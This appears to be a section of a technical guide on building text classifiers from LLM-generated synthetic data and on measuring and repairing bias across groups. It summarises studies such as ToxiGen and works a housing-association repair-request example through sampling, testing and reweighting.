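ToxiGen, the dataset of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements mentioned earlier, is the best-known attempt to use examples to control how a generator writes about identity groups. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built it to fix a problem in human-written data. People often mention minority groups online to attack them, so a classifier trained on such posts can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. In one earlier collection, more than 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic.

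For each of 13 groups, the researchers built one set of toxic examples and one of harmless ones, 26 sets in all. They took the harmless sentences from blogs and news articles and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They then prompted GPT-3 with random selections from a set, read many of its responses and added the best ones to that set. After repeating this many times, they had 20 to 50 sentences per group. People therefore selected all the examples, but GPT-3 wrote some of them.

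GPT-3 then wrote roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements about each group, so a group's name no longer predicted the label. About 98% of the statements contained no slurs or swear words, which made them useful for training classifiers to recognise subtler abuse.

Harmless examples produced the intended kind of text more reliably than toxic examples did. In a sample from the standard generation method, human annotators agreed with the intended label for 95.2% of the statements meant to be harmless but only 67.7% of those meant to be toxic. Equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts therefore did not produce equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements. If the mismatch was larger for some groups than for others, group names would still have partly predicted toxicity.

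Even with these noisy labels, the data improved two existing toxicity classifiers. The table shows their AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Human-written test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
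| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

These scores combine all the groups, so they don't show whether false alarms fell equally for each one. The researchers also chose the groups from a US perspective and left out historically dominant ones. PersonaHate, a 2026 successor, covers a broader range of groups, including men, and assigns labels after generation instead of relying on the prompt for them.

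### Correcting labels and removing off-topic texts

The study by Chung, Kamar and Amershi is the main source for the claim that human relabelling fixes varied but error-prone synthetic data. However, Chung and colleagues got their gain of 14.4 points by using the most accurate available model for each task in place of a human reviewer. The gain shows how much human relabelling could help if reviewers were as accurate and consistent as those models.

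Checking every text would defeat much of the purpose of synthetic data, so the researchers also tried checking only 90, 180 or 270 texts. They used the checked texts to train small classifiers that corrected the rest. For each class, they combined the small classifier's confidence with the label in the original prompt:

score = 0.3 × (1 if the prompt requested this class, otherwise 0) + 0.7 × confidence

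Suppose a prompt requested an urgent message, but the small classifiers' confidence is 0.2 for "urgent" and 0.8 for "routine". The scores are 0.44 for "urgent" and 0.56 for "routine", so the message's label changes to "routine".

With 180 checked texts, a classifier trained on the most varied data did better than GPT-3 did when it sorted the texts itself using examples. Variety also helped more when the labels were accurate. Using both techniques for increasing variety raised accuracy by 17.8 points when the researchers corrected every label, but by only 9.4 points when they corrected none.

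A random sample of 180 texts would protect small groups poorly. If a group wrote 2% of the texts, the sample would contain about four of its texts, too few for the small classifiers to learn how its members express themselves. A developer who uses this method should check extra texts from small groups.

Removing off-topic texts helped much less and had no consistent effect on accuracy. Chung and colleagues suspect that the filter also removed useful texts close to the boundary between two classes. One of them read 360 texts for each of the eight tasks and marked those that fitted none of the classes. These made up 20.56% of the texts in a dataset of emotions, but less than 4% in each of the other seven datasets.

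Human reviewers also disagree with each other. When three people rated each ToxiGen test statement as toxic, harmless or ambiguous, all three agreed only 55% of the time. A correction therefore reflects the view of the reviewer who made it. For a subject such as hate speech, a developer should also record who the reviewers were.

### Human-written and model-written prompts compared

Few studies compare prompts written by people with prompts written by a model. The closest for classifier data is El-Hajjami and Salinesi's study of software requirements, in which a language model rewrote their hand-written template. With the rewritten prompts, the classifiers improved on two tasks but got worse on two. The new prompts cut repeated phrases by 10% to 19% but hardly changed how similar the texts were in meaning. The rewriting process rewarded only variety, so the experiment doesn't show how well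 a model would rewrite prompts if the goal were accurate labels or fair treatment of groups.

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) found an advantage for human-written instructions in training general assistants rather than classifiers. The researchers collected instructions that people had written, had an open model answer them, and fine-tuned four other models on the results. Three of the four performed better than when fine-tuned on a leading dataset whose instructions were also machine-written. The fourth, OLMo 2, performed slightly worse overall.

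Neither comparison measured bias between groups, and no other published comparison seems to have done so. The claim that human-written prompts make synthetic data fairer has therefore not been tested directly. Such a test would need several human writers and several model-written prompts, since one good or bad prompt could otherwise determine the result.

### Involving the people affected

A developer can bring in local knowledge by asking people who have it. Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023) did this for Hindi and Vietnamese in *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*. They started with 3,000 hateful posts in English, but a translated insult aimed at an American minority would teach a classifier little about hate speech in India or Vietnam. Native speakers therefore read posts in their own language and listed common hate terms and the groups and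 people that the posts attacked. A program replaced the American targets in the English posts with placeholders, translated the posts and then filled in the local targets.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic posts did about as well as those trained on the few available real ones, and sometimes better. The benefit depended on how carefully the lists were made. The Hindi list had 21 target groups and the Vietnamese list 26, compared with 140 in English. If the native speakers overlooked a group, the synthetic data would contain little or no hate speech against it.

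People from a group may also notice harms that a model misses. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024) used surveys in which LGBTQ+ and Jewish people described stereotypes about themselves. Human readers and GPT-3.5 each extracted the stereotypes from the answers, and the researchers used the two sets to build otherwise identical bias tests. They concluded that this kind of work still needs human annotation. The study covered bias tests, not training data, but a developer who asks a model to list a group's concerns runs a similar risk of missing some.

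In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), AI practitioners suggested regularly consulting experts or community members about the intended use, the test results and other important decisions. The researchers note that synthetic data otherwise reduce participation, because no one from the community writes or labels the texts. They do not settle when experts are enough and when the affected people should have a central role.

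The housing association could pay ten tenants, including several second-language writers, to write messages about repairs they have needed and to comment on a sample of generated messages. This is a sensible step, but there is little evidence on how much it would narrow the gaps in a trained classifier.

### How human examples can mislead

Human examples carry human biases. If the association takes its examples from old messages that staff labelled, and staff often treated apologetic tenants' requests as routine, the generator will learn to do the same. Using real texts then gives the developer false confidence. In the fairness collapse study, bias still grew when each prompt included three fresh human biographies.

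A few examples also can't represent a group. If second-language writers sent 10% of the requests, a random set of five messages would include none of theirs 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Including one of their messages in every prompt fixes that, but one person's habits may then stand for the whole group.

The generator may also copy the examples' wording, as Llama did in Proebsting and Poliak's study. If "the wall is sweating" appears only in an urgent example, the phrase could turn up in dozens of urgent messages and become an annotation artefact. Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate the examples without just modifying or rewriting them, but a developer still has to check whether such an instruction works.

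Copying can also expose private information. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which generated tutoring and emotional-support conversations, warns that basing synthetic data on real data does not by itself guarantee privacy.

### A procedure for choosing examples

The studies don't establish a single best method, but their results support the following procedure, shown here for the housing association.

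1. Collect examples from the people whose messages the classifier will process. The association might gather 120 real requests, remove names and addresses, and have two members of staff check the labels. None of these messages should also appear in the test set, because the generated texts could then resemble the test messages too closely.

2. Choose the number of examples per prompt by running a small trial. More examples pull the output closer to the collection, which helps only if the collection is close to the target. The developer could start with six, generate 200 messages per class and count the groups. If second-language writers are still too rare, the developer can increase the number of examples or the share that these writers contribute.

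3. Balance the examples within each class. If the target is one third second-language writers, the collection needs about 20 of their messages among 60 urgent ones and 20 among 60 routine ones. Each prompt for an urgent message would then contain two urgent messages from second-language writers and four from first-language writers. The developer should also compare length, tone and type of fault across the groups, since equal counts can hide differences in these.

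4. Draw a new set of examples for every request and store a record of which ones each prompt contained. To generate 500 urgent messages one at a time, the developer would use each of the 60 examples about 50 times. Asking for ten messages per request would reduce that to about five. If a strange phrase keeps appearing, the record will help to trace it to an example.

5. Compare every generated message with the whole collection, not just with the examples in its own prompt. Some similarity is normal, because many real tenants write "my boiler has stopped working". *Beyond Mode Collapse* therefore compared its rate of near-copies with the rate in real conversations that it had kept out of the generation process. If 3% of such real requests are near-copies of a message in the collection but 12% of the generated ones are, the generator is copying. The developer should remove the copies and count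 the groups in each class again, because the generator may have copied more from the groups with the fewest examples.

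## Testing the classifier and repairing what the prompt left

After auditing the dataset, the developer has to test the classifier on real texts, group by group. The results show which skews it has learned and help the developer choose among repairs that don't involve the prompt.

### Why the test texts should be human

If the generator never describes a damp wall as "sweating", a synthetic test set won't reveal that the classifier misses real reports worded that way.

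*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examines how generated tests differ from human ones. The three researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests: CondaQA, on negation, and DROP, on quantities. After they had revised the prompts over several rounds, one of the three judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. When 16 language researchers compared generated and human items without knowing which was which, they often preferred the generated ones, which followed the instructions more closely.

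The team then gave five models both versions of each test, using only the generated items that were valid and unambiguous. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score for how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
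| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions, and GPT-4o went from last place to first on CondaQA. A developer who compares two classifiers on generated texts could therefore pick the worse one. The generated tests were fairly small, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, and neither test involves sorting texts into classes. But the study shows that valid generated items can still be too easy, so checking their validity is not enough.

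### Errors by group and class

An average score can hide a group for which the classifier works badly. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, trained a small model on 1,000 human posts and got a macro F1 of 77.3. For the hateful class alone, F1 ranged from 75.6 on posts about sexuality to 48.5 on posts about religion.

The number of training posts did not fully explain these differences. Posts about disability were rare, yet the classifier scored 69.8 on them. Casula and Tonelli suggest that religion and origin are harder because they are broad categories in which each religion or country attracts its own insults. A developer therefore can't identify the groups a classifier handles poorly just by counting posts.

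For each group, the developer should report how many texts in each class the classifier misses and how many it wrongly assigns to that class. The housing association cares most about urgent requests that end up on the waiting list. A forum that filters hate speech also needs to know how often the classifier flags harmless posts that mention a group.

Including extra texts from a small group in the test set doesn't distort the true positive rate gap, because each rate is calculated only from one group's true members of the class. But the statistical parity difference depends partly on how common the class is in each group, so it needs a test set where those proportions are realistic.

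Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, measured this effect with language models that classified people's records. On random samples of real records, the average statistical parity difference was 138.4% larger than on test sets balanced by group and label. The true positive rate gap was also 49.7% larger, but some of that may be chance. A random sample of 512 people contains few people with some combinations of group and label, so the measured gaps vary more by chance. Because the researchers averaged the gaps' absolute values, this variation would make the average larger.

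### How many texts it takes to measure a gap

Imagine that the developer of the nurse and surgeon classifier tests it on human biographies of 200 women and 200 men who are surgeons. It recognises 150 of the women (75%) and 180 of the men (90%), a gap of 15 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

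The margin here is about 7 points, so the true gap is probably between 8 and 22 points. With only 20 women and 20 men and the same rates, the margin would be about 23 points, so the true gap could be zero or could favour women.

The 20-point gap in the housing example is based on 40 urgent requests by second-language writers and 80 by first-language writers. Its margin of error is about 16 points, so there probably is a gap, but it could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

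A random sample has to be large to include enough people from a small group. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in *Bias in Bios*, so a random sample would need about 1,370 surgeons to include 200 women. Searching specifically for women surgeons takes less work.

A developer who compares men and women in 28 professions should also expect one or two gaps to exceed their margins of error by chance, even if the classifier treats the two groups alike. A surprising gap in one profession is a reason to test that profession again with new texts.

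The formula covers only the choice of test texts, but retraining the same kind of classifier can also change the result. Casula and Tonelli repeated their experiment with five different samples of 1,000 posts, and the score for posts about religion had a standard deviation of 12 points. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* found that results varied more between runs with synthetic training data than with human data. The developer should therefore generate several datasets from the same prompts, train a classifier on each and report the range of gaps.

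### Comparing with a human baseline

A classifier trained on human texts may have a gap too, so a gap of 15 points doesn't prove that the generator caused it. Suppose a classifier trained on human texts recognises 160 of the same 200 women and 182 of the 200 men. Its gap is 11 points, so the generated data account for only about 4 of the 15 points, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

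Because both classifiers label the same biographies, the developer can look at the ones they label differently. For instance, if the women whom only the human-trained classifier labels as surgeons mostly have short biographies, the generated set may need more short biographies of women surgeons.

A developer who uses synthetic data because human data are scarce may not have enough human data for a full baseline. The housing association could instead use its records from before it had a classifier to see how often each group's urgent repairs got a same-day visit. This comparison is rougher, but it shows whether the classifier would make matters better or worse.

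### Swap tests

In a swap test, the developer changes only a name, pronoun or identity term in each text and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes. The test needs no labels and no texts written by members of the group being tested.

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, ran an early test of this kind. They had fine-tuned Flan-T5 models to find sentences in medical notes about six circumstances that affect health, such as employment, housing and social support. For the test, GPT-4 inserted a race or ethnicity and a gender into generated sentences, so that "widower" might become "Hispanic widower". The researchers compared each model's predictions with and without the added words:

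| Task | Fine-tuned Flan-T5: predictions changed | ChatGPT: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Find any mention of a circumstance | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Find circumstances that call for extra support | 9.9% | 18.2% |

On the first task, ChatGPT changed its answer significantly more often when the added gender was female. The fine-tuned models showed no significant differences between groups, though the test had only 419 sentences for the first task and 253 for the second.

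We can't tell from the results whether synthetic training data made the fine-tuned models more or less stable. Only the model for the first task had synthetic data in its training set, but the tasks and model sizes also differed. The test sentences were synthetic too, so the rates on real notes could be different.

Swapping one group for another is a better test than adding a group to a text that had none, because inserting any extra word can change a prediction. The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose the housing developer writes two versions of each of 200 real messages, one from a tenant aged 34 and one from a tenant aged 78, and the prediction differs for 20 pairs. If the older tenant gets "routine" in 18 of them, the classifier is biased against older tenants. If the pairs split 10 to 10, the classifier is unstable but not biased.

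Some of the changes in output that a swap test finds are correct. A broken boiler may be more urgent for someone who is 78, so people have to read the pairs with different outputs. A swap test also misses proxies, and no single word swap turns a first-language writer's message into a second-language writer's.

### Mixing in human data

Adding human texts is the simplest repair, and a few can make a large difference to accuracy. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human examples with GPT-3.5 examples, keeping the training set the same size. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. Scores fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, and then dropped sharply. In purely synthetic training sets of 5,000 examples, replacing just 125 with human examples reliably improved scores.

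They also estimated that matching the benefit of 200 human examples would take at least ten times as many synthetic ones on every dataset, and more than 17,000 on one. For that dataset, a human example would be worth buying at up to about 73 times the price of a synthetic one. In the film-review estimate that Li, Bonatti and colleagues cite, human labels cost only 15 to 21 times as much as GPT-3's examples. However, the human test questions came from the same collections as the human training examples, which gives human examples an advantage they might not have on new kinds of text.

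Ashok and May measured task performance, not fairness, and the two can differ. In the example of the invented biographies, if 125 of the 5,000 are human-written, "she" still favours "nurse" by 9.1 to 1, down from 9.5 to 1. The classifier may learn a lot from those 125 about how real biographies read, but the association hardly changes. To correct the result for the woman surgeon in the earlier example, more than half of the training set would have to be human-written.

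Synthetic data can also reduce the amount of human data a classifier needs. When Guevara and colleagues added 1,800 synthetic sentences to almost 30,000 human ones, they could remove about half of the human sentences before performance fell. Without the synthetic sentences, it fell after they removed 10% to 20%. However, on notes from another hospital, the models trained with synthetic data did slightly worse than those trained without it.

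Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, found that a cyberbullying classifier trained on a mix of human and synthetic messages was more accurate than one trained on the human messages alone. This was true with each of three generators. The human messages were WhatsApp messages that school students had written while acting out bullying scenarios. The researchers did not compare groups of students or victims.

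### Adding texts about neglected groups

Casula and Tonelli tried to improve their classifier on the groups where it did badly. In most versions of the experiment, they added about 30,000 synthetic posts to the same 1,000 human ones. Some came from small language models. Others were copies of the human posts with random edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, swapping two words or deleting one. For comparison, they also tried repeating the original posts.

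The table shows F1 for hateful posts about each subject. The row for generated posts is the version with the best overall score.

| Added posts | Gender | Race | Origin | Sexuality | Religion | Disability | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 69.6 | 49.7 | 75.6 | 48.5 | 69.8 | 54.5 |
| Repeated originals | 65.2 | 74.0 | 56.8 | 78.7 | 57.1 | 73.2 | 55.5 |
| Random edits | 68.7 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 80.6 | 60.1 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
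| Generated | 66.6 | 75.6 | 55.9 | 79.3 | 57.3 | 77.4 | 59.6 |
| Half edited, half generated (T5) | 69.5 | 77.8 | 59.6 | 81.5 | 62.8 | 80.8 | 58.8 |

Scores rose for every subject, and the gap between the best and worst fell from about 27 points to about 23. But random edits beat generated posts on every subject except age, and repeating the originals produced much of the gain on religion and origin. Without these comparisons, the gains would have seemed to come from the generated text. The generators had about a billion parameters each, so a current model would probably do better, but a developer should still compare it with random edits, which take almost no compute.

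Naming the subject in the generator's instructions usually produced more realistic posts with more accurate labels, but it didn't consistently produce better classifiers. Two annotators found no realistic posts among those they checked from the generated version that worked best as training data. How good a text seems to a human reader is therefore a poor guide to its value for training.

Results also differed on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that people wrote to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors. With one generator, OPT, naming the subject raised F1 for hate against disabled people from 37.2 to 53.3. With another, Flan-T5, it lowered the score from 30.7 to 25.4. (Both versions included the random edits.)

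Small test sets make gains from synthetic data hard to judge. Guevara and colleagues had only 20 training sentences about housing problems, and adding synthetic sentences raised their largest model's F1 on that class from 0.33 to 0.67. But the test set contained only four sentences about housing problems, so a change in how the model classified one or two of them could account for the whole improvement.

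### Filtering and reweighting

A developer with some human data can train a classifier on it and discard generated texts that the classifier labels differently than intended. This removes wrong labels but can unbalance the dataset. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, used a version of GPT-3 to generate about equal numbers of harmless and toxic texts for each of six datasets. They kept a text only if the classifier gave it the intended label with a confidence of at least 0.7. For one hate speech dataset, they kept 41,790 of 43,479 harmless texts but only 1,521 of 42,540 hateful ones, leaving about 27 harmless texts for every hateful one.

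Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that GPT-3's safety measures prevented it from writing the hateful texts they wanted. Adding the remaining synthetic texts to the training data did not improve the classifiers for hate speech, though it modestly improved one for patronising language.

A filter is also unreliable on the kinds of text its training data covers poorly. Casula and Tonelli trained their filter on the same 1,000 posts as their starting classifier, which was poor at detecting religious hate. Such a filter is likely to discard correctly labelled examples of the kind the classifier needs. The developer should count the discarded texts by group and class and have someone read a sample from each.

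Reweighting keeps all the texts but makes some count more during training. To remove the link between group g and label y, a common formula gives each text this weight:

weight(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

In the invented set of 1,000 biographies, 475 of the 500 nurses and 50 of the 500 surgeons are women:

| Biographies | Number | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 475 | 0.55 |
| Men nurses | 25 | 9.5 |
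| Women surgeons | 50 | 5.25 |
| Men surgeons | 450 | 0.53 |

After weighting, women make up 52.5% of each class, so "she" is no longer evidence for either class. But the classifier still has only 25 biographies of male nurses to learn from, and any odd phrase in one of them now counts 9.5 times as much. Proxies for gender, such as mentions of children, may also remain. If the generator can write varied biographies, generating more of the rare combinations is usually better than weighting.

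The developer could also give human texts more weight. The woman surgeon's case requires the human biographies to count for more than half of the total. With only 125 of them in a set of 5,000, each would need a weight of about 50, and the classifier would then learn the peculiarities of those 125 people.

### Swapped copies and fairness constraints

Instead of changing weights, the developer can add a copy of each biography with the gender reversed. "She" and "he" then appear equally often in each class, and "mother of two" becomes "father of two" in the copy. This does more than swapping pronouns alone, and the classifier learns to treat mothers and fathers alike. But it still treats parenthood as evidence for "nurse", so it is more likely to misclassify women surgeons if their real biographies mention children more often than men's do. Swapping can also produce false texts, such as a biography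 of a man with pre-eclampsia.

Fairness constraints change the training itself. In adversarial training, a second model, the adversary, tries to work out the person's group from the classifier's output. The classifier minimises:

L = classification loss − λ × adversary's loss

The classifier therefore does best when it predicts the labels well and the adversary guesses badly. The number λ sets how much accuracy the classifier may give up. The method requires each training text's group, which is easy to get for generated texts if the developer has stored the attributes named in the prompts.

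A third approach is to keep the classifier unchanged and adjust its decisions until the groups' error rates match. This usually requires knowing each person's group when the classifier is in use. The housing association would have to know every tenant's first language and be willing to treat requests differently because of it.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* also compared repairs of these kinds on real records, averaging results over four types of classifier. One task was predicting whether a person had a high income, comparing men and women. The other was predicting reoffending from court records, comparing racial groups. Correlation tuning adjusts the data to weaken the link between group and label. The method that uses swapped copies trains one model on the original records and another on the copies, then combines their predictions. SPD is the statistical parity difference, and TPR gap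 is the true positive rate gap. Both are absolute values in percentage points.

| Repair | Income: accuracy | Income: SPD | Income: TPR gap | Court: accuracy | Court: SPD | Court: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 64.6 | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5 | 13.3 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Swapped copies | 84.7 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 64.4 | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 65.3 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
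| Adjusted decisions | 82.6 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 60.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Most of these repairs lowered accuracy by less than a point. Adjusting the decisions almost closed the gaps on the court records but lowered accuracy by about four points. Relying on a single fairness measure can be misleading. On the income task, adversarial training cut the statistical parity difference by almost three-quarters but more than doubled the true positive rate gap.

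The repairs here used real training data with a column for each person's group. Developers of text classifiers often lack both. A constraint that equalises errors across groups on generated messages may not do so on real ones, so the developer has to tune it on human texts. The constraint may still fail, as the warnings, masking and alignment loss tested in the bias inheritance study did in many settings.

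### When synthetic data narrow the gap

Synthetic data can also be less biased than the human data they replace. In *Fair and Square?*, Voria, Scala and colleagues had GPT-4o generate versions of three sets of records, on credit applicants, heart patients and students. The prompts described the columns neutrally, without mentioning fairness, and included zero, one or two real records. The researchers generated three datasets with each prompt and trained 27 kinds of classifier on each dataset.

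The table gives average results for two of the three sets, with groups defined by age and sex together. A change of sign means the gap changed direction.

| Training data | Credit: accuracy | Credit: SPD | Credit: TPR gap | Students: accuracy | Students: SPD | Students: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 72.5 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 83.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Synthetic, no example | 90.8 | 17.3 | 4.4 | 72.2 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
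| Synthetic, one example | 83.8 | 5.5 | −3.6 | 51.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Synthetic, two examples | 92.4 | −44.1 | −42.5 | 51.3 | −4.4 | −1.1 |

Voria and colleagues conclude that prompts with one example can make classifiers fairer, but they measured each classifier's accuracy and fairness in this table on the same kind of data it was trained on. The classifiers trained on synthetic records were therefore tested for fairness only on synthetic records. On the student records generated with one or two examples, these classifiers were right about half the time, so the small gaps may reflect only guessing. The same is true of the heart records, where accuracy fell from 87.8% to about 50% with every prompt.

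The two remaining results, from credit records with one example and student records with none, are more promising. For the credit records, the statistical parity difference shrank but the true positive rate gap grew. For the student records, both shrank, and the best of the 27 classifiers classified 88% of real students correctly, although choosing the best one after the test makes this figure too optimistic.

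One possible reason for the gains is that GPT-4o made the groups more even. The real credit records include no single women, while the versions generated with one example had between 110 and 198 per 1,000 applicants. With two examples, which differed in both label and group, GPT-4o may have treated the differences between those two people as a general rule. One of the two-example datasets also contained applicants as old as 460.

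Synthetic data are therefore most likely to improve fairness when the real records underrepresent a group, the generator balances the number of records per group without associating the group with a particular label, and the labels still follow from the other features. A developer can check the first two conditions by counting records, but needs to test the classifier on real records to learn whether it is fairer to real people.

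### Choosing the next step

The developer should set limits before running the test, for example that the classifier may miss no more than 10% of any group's urgent requests. It also helps to use half of the human texts to compare repairs and keep the other half for a final test. Otherwise, the developer may choose a repair that only happened to suit the texts used in the comparison.

Go back to the prompt if:

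- the classifier misses a kind of text that is rare in the generated data, and the generator writes it well when asked;
- the classifier relies on a phrase that the generator overuses in one class;
- predictions in a swap test change mainly in one direction, and those of a classifier trained on human data do not.

Collect more human data if:

- the margin of error is too wide to tell whether a group is over the limit;
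- the classifier misses real texts whose wording the generator doesn't produce, even with examples in the prompt;
- the generated data match the target, but the gap on human texts remains;
- a classifier trained on human data has the same gap, in which case people should first check the human labels for bias.

Do not use the classifier to make decisions on its own if:

- a group is still over the limit after the repairs;
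- the developer can't find enough human texts from an affected group to test it;
- the gap closes only because the classifier now makes more mistakes about the group it used to serve better.

The housing association would fall under the last heading because its classifier currently misses 30% of urgent requests from second-language writers, three times the limit. Staff should therefore keep reading every message until a new version passes.
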